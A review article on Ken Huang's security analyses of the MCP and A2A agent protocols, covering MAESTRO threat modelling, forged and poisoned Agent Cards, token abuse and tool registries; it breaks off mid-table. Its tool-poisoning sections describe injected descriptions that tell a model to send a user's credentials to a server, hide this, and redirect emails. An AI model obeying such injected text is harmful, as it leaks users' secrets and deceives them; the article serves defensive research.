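# Ken Huang on the security of the agent protocols MCP and A2A

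## The two protocols and Huang's threat-modelling method

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) are open standards for connecting AI agents to other software. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as querying a database or sending an email, and other code carries them out. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 so that AI applications could find and use external tools and data through a common interface. In April 2025, Google released A2A, which lets one agent find another and give it tasks. With both protocols, an agent relies on text and software that somebody else controls.

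Ken Huang has studied the security of both protocols since April 2025, mostly with co-authors. He is a Fellow of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association that publishes security guidance, and co-chairs its AI safety working groups. He also heads DistributedApps.ai, a training and consulting company. He analyses the protocols with MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method he published two months before A2A appeared.

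### One request through MCP

An MCP system has a host, one or more clients, one or more servers, and a language model. The host is the AI application the user has open, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools or data, either on the user's own machine or over the internet. The host creates a separate client for each server, and that client is the component that handles the connection. The host uses the language model to interpret the user's request.

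Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses the weather in San Francisco as its example. The client first requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain English, and the inputs the tool accepts; one tool gives the current weather anywhere in the world. The host merges the lists from all its servers and gives the combined list to the model along with the user's question. The model selects the weather tool and fills in the city. The client sends that call to the server, which returns a line of text (68°F, partly cloudy). The host passes the text to the model, which writes the answer.

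The model selects a tool by reading descriptions that the server's operator wrote. The official MCP specification recommends that application developers always let a person refuse a tool call, but the protocol does not enforce this. According to the MCP architecture page, the design keeps the full conversation with the host and gives a server only the context it needs.

Huang's 2025 analyses concern an older form of MCP. Through the November 2025 version, a client calling a remote server had to open a session and attach the session's identifier to every later request, as Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) shows. The July 2026 version removed the session, and each request now carries everything the server needs to process it. The model still chooses tools from their descriptions.

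### One task through A2A

In *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* (2025), Idan Habler, Ken Huang, Vineeth Sai Narajala and Prashant Kulkarni describe an insurer's claim agent that hands the car-rental part of a claim to a specialised rental agent.

The claim agent begins by fetching the rental agent's Agent Card, a public file that lists the agent's name, skills, address and authentication requirements. Authentication means checking that a party is who it claims to be. The claim agent might authenticate with an access token, a string of characters that a server accepts as proof of permission to make certain requests. Authorization is the separate decision about what an authenticated agent may do, such as whether it may book a car or only look up prices.

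The claim agent then sends a task with a unique identifier over an encrypted connection. The rental agent reports the task's status as it works. If it needs more information, it marks the task as waiting for input, and the claim agent replies under the same identifier. The task ends as completed, failed or canceled, and the rental agent returns any output as an "artifact", which can be a file, a report or structured data.

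Each agent uses MCP internally, the rental agent to query vehicle inventories and process the rental agreement, and the claim agent to read policy databases. Neither agent needs to know how the other does this. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the client gets a card, a task identifier and a series of states but cannot see the other agent's tools, memory or plan.

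Some of the names in A2A have changed since Huang's papers. The Agent Card has moved from `agent.json` to `agent-card.json`, and the command `tasks/send` has become `SendMessage`. Version 1.0, which the project froze in March 2026, also added states for tasks that the remote agent rejects and tasks that must wait for authorization. The sequence of card, task and result is unchanged.

### Why text can act as an instruction

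In a conventional program, the developer decides which text is a command and which is data, and an attacker needs a bug to turn one into the other. A language model receives the user's question, the tool descriptions, the tool results and the contents of Agent Cards as one sequence of text, and derives its next action from all of it. Developers can train a model to give some parts more weight than others, but training does not guarantee that it will. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that the model reads as data but that contains instructions meant to change what it does. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, compare it to running an attacker's code, with natural language as the code and the model as the interpreter. An attacker can place such text in an Agent Card or in a tool description. The second method is called tool poisoning.

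The usual security measures help only in part. A correctly authenticated server can still return hostile text. A digital signature, computed from a file with a secret key, lets others check which key signed the file and whether it has been altered since. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare notes that the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key that signed an Agent Card. The wording of a signed card can also still be harmful. Authorization is more useful here, because it limits a manipulated model to what its access tokens permit.

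### MAESTRO

A threat model is a structured account of what an attacker could target in a system, how they could do it, what the effect would be, and what would prevent it. The best-known method for building one is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws the system as a set of components, marks the trust boundaries where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, and asks which of the six threats could occur at each.

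Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, compared STRIDE and five other methods and found similar gaps in all of them. He considered STRIDE a solid starting point for ordinary threats. But it did not explicitly cover attacks on machine learning, such as corrupting a model's training data, and it was poorly suited to systems that make their own decisions. His example is a stock-trading agent that, once corrupted, maximises losses. STRIDE also did not explicitly cover interactions between agents, such as several colluding to manipulate prices.

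The argument Leath and Huang gave a year later is probably the better one. STRIDE works well when trust boundaries stay where the analyst drew them. But a single message to an agent can lead the model to read a file, run a command, query a database and send the result to an outside address. Each step crosses a different boundary, and the model chooses the steps while the system is running.

MAESTRO stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. It divides an agent system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each.

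| Layer | Contents | One threat on Huang's list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model or other core model | Inputs crafted to make the model err |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and the pipelines that feed the agent | Tampering with stored data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software used to build agents | Malicious code in a library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers, containers and cloud services | An infected container image |
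| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | False monitoring data that hides an incident |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that cut across all the other layers | Evasion of an AI security agent |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The marketplace where agents meet users and applications | Impersonation of a legitimate agent |

An analysis has six steps. First, the analyst sorts the system's parts into the layers. In the insurance example, the models behind the two agents belong to Layer 1, the policy and vehicle records to Layer 2, the A2A software to Layer 3, and the interactions between the agents to Layer 7. Second, the analyst goes through the threats listed for each layer and adapts them to the system. Third, the analyst looks for attacks that pass from one layer to another. The fourth step is to rank the threats by their estimated likelihood and impact, and the fifth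 is to plan defences against the highest-ranked ones. Finally, the analyst puts the defences in place and keeps monitoring, revising the threat model as the system changes.

Huang illustrates the third step with an attacker who exploits a flaw in the container infrastructure (Layer 4) to reach a running agent. The attacker then inserts malicious data into the agent's data store (Layer 2), and the model (Layer 1) learns from it at the next update. Inspecting the model alone would not reveal where the problem began. Habler and colleagues see a similar danger in using the two protocols together, because weak authentication in A2A could give an attacker access to the tools an agent reaches through MCP.

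STRIDE is still useful, and Huang presents MAESTRO as an extension of it and other older methods. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, tests both methods on an agent that books flights. If the agent only retrieves records from an internal database, it faces nearly the same threats as an ordinary program would, and STRIDE is enough. MAESTRO becomes useful once the agent deals with outside vendors, because a vendor's reply could contain injected text that makes the agent skip an approval step.

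Others have kept STRIDE. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a category for attacks specific to AI agents. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes a system for collecting information on MCP threats. It uses a catalogue of 38 threats that assigns each to a STRIDE category, even though STRIDE was not designed for attacks on a model's reasoning. The old categories can evidently still label these attacks, but MAESTRO has the advantage of prompting the analyst to look for them and trace their effects before classifying them.

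### MAESTRO in a release pipeline

A threat model goes out of date when developers give an agent a new tool or rewrite its instructions. Leath and Huang therefore propose repeating the analysis automatically for every pull request (a proposed code change). They use TITO (Threat In and Threat Out), an open-source scanner that Steven Leath created. It searches the code for features typical of agents, such as calls to a language model, lists of tools and stored memory. It then assigns these features to MAESTRO layers and traces how data flows between them. The results appear as a comment on the pull request. If the scanner finds a threat above a chosen severity, the check fails and the pipeline blocks the change. TITO can also compare the new version with the old one and report only the threats that the change introduces or alters.

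Their sample scan covers an assistant that can run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds TITO found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. The most severe was an exposed access key, which ordinary scanners also catch. The more interesting finding was that user text went straight to the model, and the model's output went straight to the tools without a permission check. A successful prompt injection would therefore give an attacker roughly the powers of someone logged in to the machine. Because the assistant stored its conversations, the injected text could also influence later ones.

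The example makes a good case for tracing paths through the code, but it is weaker evidence that the scanner works in general. Leath and Huang report that teams who adopted it changed how they write code, but they give no figures for this, or for how many threats the scanner misses or wrongly reports. TITO analyses only Layers 1 to 3, and Leath and Huang say that the other four, including Layer 7, where agents from different organisations interact, will need information from running systems. A scan of a company's own code also won't normally cover the tool descriptions that an outside MCP server supplies at run time.

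### A way of organising judgement

MAESTRO's main limit is that it helps people think through risks but does not measure them. The fourth step refers to a "risk measurement and risk matrix", but Huang's article sets out neither. When Habler and colleagues applied the method to a document-processing system, they rated the likelihood of attack as high, explaining only briefly that anyone can discover the Agent Cards and that several vendors are involved. Such a rating can help a team decide what to fix first, but it does not estimate how often an attack would succeed.

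Two competent analysts could sort the same weakness into different layers, which matters little for fixing it but makes counts of threats per layer hard to compare. Huang's original list puts the misuse of tools in Layer 7, *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) puts it in Layer 3, and Bishop Fox discusses it under Layer 4. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of a payments protocol for agents, needed its own rules for such cases, for example that a threat belongs in Layer 1 only if it depends on how the model behaves.

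Huang's later work on AAGATE, a design for a platform that supervises agents, separates finding risks from scoring them. It uses MAESTRO to identify risks, a scoring system called AIVSS to rate them, and a decision procedure called SSVC to choose the response. In one illustration, two problems have almost the same conventional severity, 9.4 and 9.3 out of 10, but a second score for risks specific to agents separates them. The misuse of a tool ends at 8.7, and the platform isolates the agent. An anomaly in the software supply chain ends at 5.0 and is tracked and patched. The numbers make the reasoning easier to inspect, but people still have to choose the scales and weights. *MATRA* (2026), another risk method for agents, likewise describes its scales as a way to turn expert judgement into ratings for relative comparison.

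## April 2025: the threat models of Agent2Agent

Huang co-wrote two analyses of A2A's security in April 2025, the month the protocol was released. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) lists fourteen threats and places each in one of MAESTRO's seven layers. The paper by Habler and colleagues builds on that article, describing ten threats, applying them to two imagined systems and adding detailed advice for developers. Both analyses are based on the protocol's design and report no attacks on running agents.

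### Fourteen threats and their ratings

For most threats, Huang and Habler name a weakness, a route of attack, a risk rating and several defences.

| Layer | Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input that makes the model write harmful messages | High | Potentially high | High |
| 1 | Copying a model by questioning it repeatedly | Low | Potentially high | Medium |
| 2 | Malicious data in messages | Medium-high | High | High |
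| 2 | Disclosure of sensitive information | Medium | Medium-high | Elevated |
| 3 | Impersonation of an agent | Medium | High | High |
| 3 | Malicious content injected into messages | High | Potentially high | High |
| 3 | Forcing the use of an older protocol version | Low | Potentially high | Medium |
| 3 | A server posing as a trusted company's | Medium | Potentially very high | High |
| 4 | Flooding a server with requests | Medium-high | High | High |
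| 5 | Tampering with logs | Medium | Potentially high | Medium-High |
| 6 | Theft of an agent's credentials | High | High | High |
| 6 | Unlawful handling of personal data | Medium-high | Potentially high | High |
| 6 | Abuse of delegated authority | None given | None given | None given |
| 7 | A compromised agent attacking others | Medium-low | Potentially very high | High |

Nine of the thirteen rated threats are rated High, so the ratings give a team little help in deciding what to fix first. Huang and Habler do not define their scale or cite data for the ratings, and nearly identical inputs get different ratings. Agent impersonation, with medium likelihood and high impact, is High, while log tampering, with medium likelihood and "potentially high" impact, is Medium-High. "Elevated" appears once, without explanation. The protocol was a few weeks old and had no record of incidents, so these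 ratings are first impressions. Huang and Habler advise readers to set priorities for their own application.

The entries also overlap. Three of them, in Layers 1, 2 and 3, involve an attacker putting hostile content into a message. Listing them separately brings out different defences: checking what the model writes, tracking where data came from, and signing messages. The list is therefore useful as a checklist, but it contains fewer than fourteen distinct attacks.

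Habler and colleagues rate their two case studies but not their ten threats. One case study is the document-processing system whose risk they rated high. In the other, departments of an organisation send sensitive data to a central A2A server for analysis, and the likelihood of attack is "Medium-High" because of "complexity, distributed trust". The defences for it include differential privacy, which adds noise to results so that nobody can infer one person's record. This would protect the data from curious analysts but not from the forged Agent Cards and repeated requests that the case study also lists, which need the defences described below.

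### Forged Agent Cards and false servers

A client agent learns from the Agent Card where to send its tasks, so an attacker who can supply a false card can receive them. Habler and colleagues describe an attacker who registers a domain name that differs from a real company's by a letter or two and publishes a forged card there. A client that trusts the card sends its tasks, and any data in them, to the attacker's server. Alternatively, the attacker can tamper with the system that translates domain names into network addresses, so that traffic for the company's real domain goes to a false server. An attacker can also impersonate the client, using stolen credentials to ask a legitimate agent for information.

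Mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides prove their identity with certificates, protects well against redirected traffic. The connection fails because the false server has no valid certificate for the real company's domain. Mutual TLS protects much less against a lookalike domain, because the attacker owns that domain and can get a valid certificate for it. To detect the lookalike, the client has to know in advance which name or certificate to expect.

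Huang and Habler also wanted A2A to require decentralized identifiers (DIDs). A DID points to a document that lists its holder's public keys, and an agent proves that it controls the DID by signing with the matching private key. The DID can stay the same when the agent moves to another host. But anyone can create one, so someone must still verify which company a DID belongs to. Huang and Habler wanted a trusted registry to do this, an idea Huang soon developed further with other co-authors.

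Huang and Habler's most unusual proposal is a public log of Agent Cards. They modelled it on Certificate Transparency, which publicly records web certificates so that a domain's owner can spot one issued without permission. An agent could check that the card it received matched the logged version, and a company could search the log for cards that misused its name. They add that a certificate authority would have to confirm who operates a server before its card entered the log. Most of the protection would come from that check, because without it the log would also accept lookalike cards.

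### A signed card, step by step

Both April analyses recommend signing Agent Cards, and A2A 1.0 defines how to do it. When the insurer's claim agent is looking for the car-rental agent, an attacker could copy the rental company's signed card, change only the address for receiving tasks, and get the claim agent to fetch the copy. Ghumare reports this attack, called "shadowing", from Fu, Chen and colleagues, in *Safeguarding AI Agents*, a guide from the security company Palo Alto Networks.

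Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the claim agent removes the signature from the card, drops fields that hold only default values, and arranges the rest in a fixed order and format, so the same card always produces the same bytes. The agent then obtains the public key and checks the signature against those bytes. The check fails because the attacker's new address has changed them.

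The attacker could delete the signature, which works against any client that accepts unsigned cards, or sign the altered card with their own key. The header of a signature may contain a web address where clients can find the public key. Whoever signs the card writes that header, so an attacker can supply both the signature and the key that confirms it. To catch this, the claim agent must already hold the rental company's key or accept keys only from sources it has reason to trust. The A2A specification allows clients to keep a store of trusted keys but does not require it.

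Signing is optional and verification is recommended. Under the specification, Agent Cards "MAY" carry a signature, and clients "SHOULD" verify at least one before trusting a card. Software can also leave both steps optional. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers must switch on signing and verification separately, as AG2's *Card Signing* explains. An overview from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, describes signed cards as providing "cryptographic identity verification". That description is too strong, because a valid signature from an unknown key doesn't establish who signed the card.

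Huang and his co-authors recommended signing cards before A2A supported it. Version 0.3 added a signature field in July 2025, and version 1.0 settled the method. The timing does not show that they caused the change. Ghumare cites the Cloud Security Alliance analysis when explaining why cards need checking, but does not credit it with the new feature. Signing is also the standard protection against file tampering, so A2A's designers could easily have chosen it independently.

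### Hostile instructions in a genuine card

The rental company could also be real but malicious, or an intruder could control its systems and signing key. The attacker could then add a plain English instruction to the card's description of the booking skill, telling the reader to attach the customer's complete claim file to every request. The claim agent's model reads the card while planning the booking and may follow the instruction. The security checks would not prevent this, because the signature is valid, the certificate and the DID belong to the right company, and the public log holds an identical copy of the card.

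This is the poisoned Agent Card, the last of the ten threats in the paper by Habler and colleagues and the paper's most important addition to the article. They rightly recommend treating the contents of every card as untrusted input. To do this, they propose whitelisting characters, escaping special characters, checking the card's structure against a schema, and using a Content Security Policy.

None of these would stop the sentence about the claim file. A whitelist has to permit letters, spaces and full stops because legitimate descriptions use them, and the hostile sentence contains nothing else. The sentence would also pass a schema check, which confirms only that the description is text. Escaping prevents a browser or database from running special characters as code, but a language model still reads the same words. A Content Security Policy limits what a web page may load in a browser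 and doesn't affect what a language model reads. These measures are of some use against attacks that rely on markup, invisible characters or malformed fields.

A filter that looks for commands instead of characters would have to determine what each command was for, because legitimate cards are full of them too. The sample card in the A2A specification, which belongs to a route-planning agent, includes "Show me a map visualizing all coffee shops within a 1-mile radius" among its examples of suitable requests.

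Limiting what the claim agent can disclose is more promising. If the component that talks to outside agents receives only the driver's name, the dates and the class of car, it has no claim file to attach. Huang and Habler propose similar measures against the disclosure of sensitive information, namely access controls that depend on the task and guardrails against sharing restricted data. An operator could also keep card text away from the model by fixing in advance which agent handles which task. Ghumare mentions such a routing table as the alternative to letting a model match tasks to agents, since A2A describes skills only through names, tags and examples. But the agent could then no longer find new partners by itself.

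The poisoned card is another weakness that analysts can sort into different MAESTRO layers. Huang and Habler place Agent Cards in Layer 3, with the A2A software. The paper places the poisoned card in Layers 1 and 2, because the card is data that a model reads. The paper's second case study lists the attack under Layer 2 alone. Here the choice of layer can affect the defence, because an analyst who looked up Agent Cards under Layer 3 would find the advice on forgery but could miss the advice on hostile text.

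### Replayed tasks

An attacker who gets a copy of a valid A2A request may be able to resend it. The rental agent would then book a second car, or a payment agent would pay twice.

Habler and colleagues propose that each request carry a timestamp and a nonce, a random value used only once. The server refuses any request that repeats a nonce or is older than, say, five minutes, so it needs to remember nonces only for that long. An attacker could pass both checks by inserting a new nonce and the current time, so the paper's list also includes a message authentication code, computed from the message and a secret key that both parties share. Without the key, the attacker cannot produce a correct code for the altered request.

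The paper also suggests designing tasks so that repeating them has no further effect. If the rental agent allows one booking per claim number, a replayed request returns the existing booking. This also covers accidental repeats, such as when a client resends a request after losing its connection.

Encryption makes such requests hard to capture in transit, and A2A 1.0 requires it in production. An attacker would more likely find one in a log or on a compromised machine. Protection against replay remains optional, because the A2A specification allows servers to use message identifiers to detect duplicates but does not require it. Message identifiers matter more now than in 2025, when the client chose the task's identifier and a server could notice the same one arriving twice. In version 1.0 the server creates a new identifier for each new task, so a server that ignores message identifiers could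 treat a replayed booking as a new one.

### Tokens and delegated authority

Many A2A systems use JSON Web Tokens as access tokens. Each token is a signed statement of who issued it, which service it is for, when it expires and what its holder may do. Habler and colleagues warn about servers that don't fully check these tokens. If the rental agent does not check the signature, an attacker can forge a token. If it ignores the intended recipient, a token issued for a hotel service will also work for car rentals. If it ignores the expiry date, it will accept an expired token taken from a log.

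A stolen token passes all of these checks because it is genuine. The paper's defences against token theft are secure storage, regular replacement, short lifetimes and mutual TLS. Mutual TLS is most useful when the server ties the token to the client's certificate, because a thief would then also need the client's private key.

An agent can abuse delegated authority without stealing anything. The customer lets the claim agent act for them, the claim agent passes some of that permission to the rental agent, and the rental agent uses it for more than the customer intended. Huang and Habler cover this threat in one sentence and propose three defences: explicit consent from the user, detailed auditing and strict token validation. Validation would catch an agent that goes beyond what its token permits, but it would not help if the token permits too much, and auditing finds the damage only afterwards.

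Louck, Stulman and Dvir took up this problem in May 2025 in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*. In their example, a user asks an agent to book a vacation. The agent reads the whole calendar, including medical appointments, and gives a booking agent a payment token that stays valid for hours or days. They propose tokens that last between 30 seconds and five minutes and permit only a specific action, such as paying $1,000 to a named hotel on a given date. The agent would see only the user's free times in the calendar. One approval could cover a related set of payments, such as the hotel, a $500 flight and a $50 taxi, because people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them.

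These proposals are much more concrete than the three defences in the April article, and narrow tokens address that article's main gap. Louck and colleagues support them with earlier research and with flaws in other products, such as GitLab's continued acceptance of revoked tokens, but did not test them on an A2A system. In their improved booking, the agent itself displays the purchase for the user to approve, so a manipulated agent could describe it falsely. The bank then asks the user for a code or a fingerprint, which helps only if the bank shows the real amount and recipient.

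A2A 1.0 partly addresses this by adding a state for tasks awaiting authorization, which lets an agent ask the client for further permission. The A2A specification recommends delivering the resulting credential directly to the agent that needs it, because passing it along a chain of agents exposes it to all of them. Ghumare adds that pausing a task does not itself grant permission, and that a credential obtained for one step does not automatically cover later ones. Each developer still decides how much authority a token should carry.

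### Signed payment mandates

Payments make this question harder to avoid, since a shop or bank needs evidence that the customer agreed to a purchase an agent made. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an extension of A2A and MCP, provides that evidence in signed records called mandates. Ken Huang and Jerry Huang, an engineering fellow at the investment firm Kleiner Perkins, examined AP2 in October 2025 in *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, which describes two kinds of purchase.

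When the customer is present, the shopping agent negotiates a cart and the merchant signs it. The customer then reviews the exact items and total on a trusted screen and signs with a key held in the device's hardware. This Cart Mandate fixes the weakness in the vacation example because the agent no longer controls what the customer sees. If anyone changes the price afterwards, the signatures no longer match.

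If the customer will be absent at the time of purchase, they sign an Intent Mandate in advance, with limits such as a product category, a budget and an expiry time. The agent might wait for a price to drop before it buys. The merchant checks the purchase against the limits, and if a detail such as shipping is still open, the customer has to approve the final cart. The bank receives a separate Payment Mandate that records whether the customer was present.

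An Intent Mandate proves that the customer set the limits, but not that the agent chose well within them. Huang and Huang recognise this and, using both STRIDE and MAESTRO, describe how a manipulated model could favour malicious merchants and how injected text could divert the agent to a fake seller. They score the Intent Mandate's severity at 7.2 out of 10, against 5.8 for the Cart Mandate. They recommend an expiry time of about 24 hours and, for expensive purchases, agreement among several agents. The short expiry limits how long a bad mandate can do harm. Agreement among agents is less reassuring, since they might all read the same malicious product page.

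Some of the proposed code is too weak for the threats it targets. The filter for prompt injection deletes anything between angle brackets, which removes web markup but leaves an English instruction intact. The character whitelist of six months earlier had much the same weakness. The code also adds a checksum to each message to guard against tampering, but an attacker who can alter the message can also calculate a new checksum, so the protection has to come from the signatures and the encrypted connection.

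Huang and Huang also report that in 10,000 simulated transactions AP2 reduced fraud from 2.1% to 1.15%. They do not describe how the simulated customers, merchants or attackers behaved, so the figures are not evidence of how much fraud AP2 would prevent.

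## April and May 2025: false tool descriptions and the registry proposal

Text in a tool description can manipulate a model, just as a poisoned Agent Card can. Invariant Labs, a company that builds security tools for agents, disclosed this attack on 1 April 2025 and named it tool poisoning. Later that month, Huang and two co-authors described a wider problem, tool squatting, and proposed a registry to prevent it.

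### Tool poisoning

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes two experiments with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In the first, the researchers set up an MCP server with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read a file of credentials and the user's private login key, pass their contents to the tool as an extra input, and hide this from the user. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor sent the secrets to the server. The user had to approve the call, but Cursor's approval dialog did not show the full input.

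In the second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to both a trusted server for sending email and the malicious server. This time the addition tool's description claimed that all emails had to go to a certain address. Cursor then sent the user's emails there, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent did not need to call the malicious tool, because the model had already read its description. Invariant Labs calls this "shadowing", a word others use for a different attack, copying Agent Cards.

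A server can also show a harmless description when the user approves the tool and replace it later, which Invariant Labs calls a "rug pull". The proposed remedy is for the client to store a hash of the approved description, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, and check the current description against it before using the tool. Both experiments show that the attack works on one client, but they give no success rate.

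### Tool squatting

*Securing GenAI Multi-Agent Systems Against Tool Squatting* (Narajala, Huang and Habler, 2025) defines tool squatting as registering or representing a tool deceptively to mislead agents or exploit the way they find tools. The name comes from domain squatting. The paper lists three forms in MCP: an administrator registers a fake tool, an insider alters the description of a real one, or someone runs a server that imitates a trusted tool.

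Tool poisoning and tool squatting overlap when an attacker changes a description to mislead the model. But squatting does not need hidden instructions. A fake payment tool with an ordinary description can collect payment details from every agent that mistakes it for the real one. The adding tool in the email experiment does add numbers, but it is dangerous because of the text about another tool in its description. The two cases need different defences, because a scan for hidden instructions would miss the fake payment tool, and a check on who runs a server would miss hostile text from its rightful owner.

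### The Data Aggregator

The main example in the paper is an internal company tool called Data Aggregator, whose description reads "Aggregates sales data from specified sources." A disgruntled employee, or an attacker using an employee's account, gains access to the MCP server and edits the description, adding that the tool also sends a copy of the data to an external backup service, which the attacker controls. An agent with permission to use the tool reads the new description, treats the backup as a normal feature, and requests sales data as usual.

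The data may not reach the attacker, because the server still runs its original code, which returns the data only to the agent. Narajala and colleagues write that the agent "might" then contact the backup service itself. It would need another way to reach an outside address, such as a tool for web requests. They add that the insider could also change the tool's code to send the data. In that case the false description only makes the transfer look legitimate, and correcting it would not stop the leak.

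### The registry, step by step

The proposed defence is a central registry of approved tools and agents, run by the company. It has five main steps.

The first is registration. An administrator enters each tool's name, description, address, inputs, version and software dependencies. The administrator also registers each agent, with its roles and a list of tools it may use, and the agent receives a credential that proves its identity to the registry. If the Data Aggregator was registered before the insider's edit, the registry would hold its original description.

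The next step is authenticated discovery, in which an agent looking for a tool must identify itself and the registry shows it only the tools that company policy allows. The registry can also sign its entries so that the agent can detect tampering. An agent that relied on this entry would read the original description, which doesn't mention the backup service.

Before calling the tool, the agent has to request access. The registry then checks that the agent is still registered, that the tool is on its list, and that the policy permits the operation. Policies can set further conditions. For example, the paper's sample policy for a text summariser allows 1,000 requests a day. These checks would not stop the attack, because the agent is allowed to use the Data Aggregator.

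The policy can also require a minimum trust score, which editing the tool's description does not change. The score depends on how current the tool's software is, how serious the known flaws in its dependencies are, how well the vendor has patched earlier flaws, and whether there are signs of ongoing exploitation.

Finally, the registry issues a just-in-time credential, a short-lived token that works only for the approved tool and operation. This limits the damage from a stolen token, but it would do little to protect the sales data in the example. The agent has a legitimate reason to fetch that data, and the attacker's service would accept a copy of it without a token.

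### The missing comparison

The registry therefore stops the attack only if the agent uses the registered description. But an MCP host normally gives the model the descriptions that the server sends, so the model would read the insider's version even if the registry held a different one.

The host has to replace the server's description with the registered one, or compare the two and refuse the tool if they differ. Narajala and colleagues come close to requiring this when they write that the registry or the agent can use the stored information to check a tool's advertised capabilities. However, they describe an access request in eleven stages, from checking the agent's identity to logging the result, and none involves comparing descriptions.

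The missing check could use the fingerprints that Invariant Labs had recommended. The registry would store one for each tool, which would also cover the names and descriptions of the tool's inputs, since the model reads those. With a central registry, one review protects every agent in the company, whereas separate clients would each have to ask their own users. However, someone must approve even harmless edits. A fingerprint also shows only that the text is unchanged, so the reviewer has to notice any hostile instructions before registering the tool.

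### The rogue administrator

In the paper's second example, a rogue administrator registers a malicious tool named "SecureCodeAnalyzerV2", which supposedly finds and repairs security flaws in software. The administrator then changes the access policy so that agents may use it on all the company's code, and the tool inserts backdoors. The registry would not stop this, because the attacker controls the registrations and policies its checks depend on.

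Yet the limitations section states, "We are assuming we always have a trusted administrator." That assumption rules out the second example. It also weakens the paper's claim that administrator-controlled registration prevents malicious entries.

The paper's overview partly addresses this by mentioning two-person review as one way to approve tools and agents. If the software enforced this review, a rogue administrator could not register the fake analyser alone. The rule would also have to cover changes to access policies, and the second reviewer would need to examine the tool's code, since its description looks harmless. But the paper's step-by-step registration procedure involves only one administrator.

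The trust score would not help either. Narajala and colleagues list a "measurable" score among their contributions, but they leave its formula and weights to future work. They give a sample tool a score of 92 without showing how they calculated it. Any formula using the factors they name would mostly measure how well a tool is maintained, so a malicious tool built from up-to-date libraries could score highly.

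They also leave simulated attacks to future work. The paper outlines a possible implementation, including the web framework and database, but reports no results from running it, so the case for the registry rests on its design. The registry is a sound way to control which agents can use which tools, and Narajala and colleagues acknowledge some of its drawbacks: administrators could become a bottleneck, a central service could fail, and flaws in a tool's own code would remain.

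### The Agent Name Service

No single company can approve every agent on the internet. In *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (May 2025), Huang, Narajala and colleagues proposed a directory for agents from many organisations, modelled on the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into network addresses. ANS covers A2A agents and MCP tools.

To register an agent, its operator sends the agent's details to a registration authority, which checks the operator's identity. A certificate authority then issues a certificate that links the agent's public key to its name. The name includes the protocol, the agent, its main capability, its provider and its version. For example, it might identify version 2.1 of AcmeCorp's document translator.

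Another agent can look up this name and specify which versions it accepts. ANS selects the newest suitable version, verifies the signature and certificate on its record, and returns its address. The two agents then communicate directly. The agent that looked up the name may keep the address for a limited time, five minutes by default, before checking again.

The company registry controls whether an agent may use a tool. ANS establishes who operates an agent and where to find it, but the client must decide whether to trust that operator. ANS can store MCP tool descriptions, so a client could in principle compare them with the descriptions the server sends, but the lookup procedure does not include this comparison.

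Huang and colleagues also propose testing whether agents can do what they advertise. The directory might send a sentiment-analysis agent a text whose sentiment is already known and check its answer. This could expose an agent that does its job badly, but not the altered Data Aggregator, which still aggregates data correctly.

An attacker might insert false records into a public directory, which Huang and colleagues call registry poisoning. They propose identity checks at registration, signed responses and strict access controls on the database as defences. Someone might also register as a provider under another company's name. Huang and colleagues suggest that preventing this could require a governing body similar to ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names.

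The proposal leaves open whether one organisation should run the directory. A centralised version would be simpler to manage but have a single point of failure. In a federated version, separate registries would work together, but they would need to agree on which certificate authorities to trust and how to exchange records. Otherwise an agent in one registry might be unable to find or verify an agent in another.

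*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a draft that Huang co-wrote, ties every agent's identity to a domain name. The registration authority verifies that the operator controls the domain. DNS already allocates domain names, so this largely avoids the need for a new body to allocate them. The owner of a lookalike domain would still pass the check.

In June 2026 the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, said it intended to launch ANS. Huang welcomed the foundation's neutral governance as a way to ensure that "no single actor can compromise the integrity of agent discovery". Neutral governance can keep one company from controlling the rules, but the directory's keys and servers will still need technical protection. The foundation formally welcomed the project on 10 November, according to 3BL Media's *Linux Foundation Welcomes Agent Name Service*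 (2026). Developers can already try a reference implementation, but the specifications are still drafts, according to the project's website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*.

### How often tool attacks succeed

Evidence on success rates came from researchers other than Ken Huang. Charoes Huang, Xin Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients in November 2025 and reported the results in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). They ran a malicious server on their own machine and tried four attacks through tool descriptions: reading secret files, secretly logging the user's activity, creating a phishing link, and running a script from the internet. They rated a client "safe" if it prevented the attack, "partial" if the attack went ahead with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" if it succeeded undetected.

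| Client | Secret files | Logging | Phishing link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
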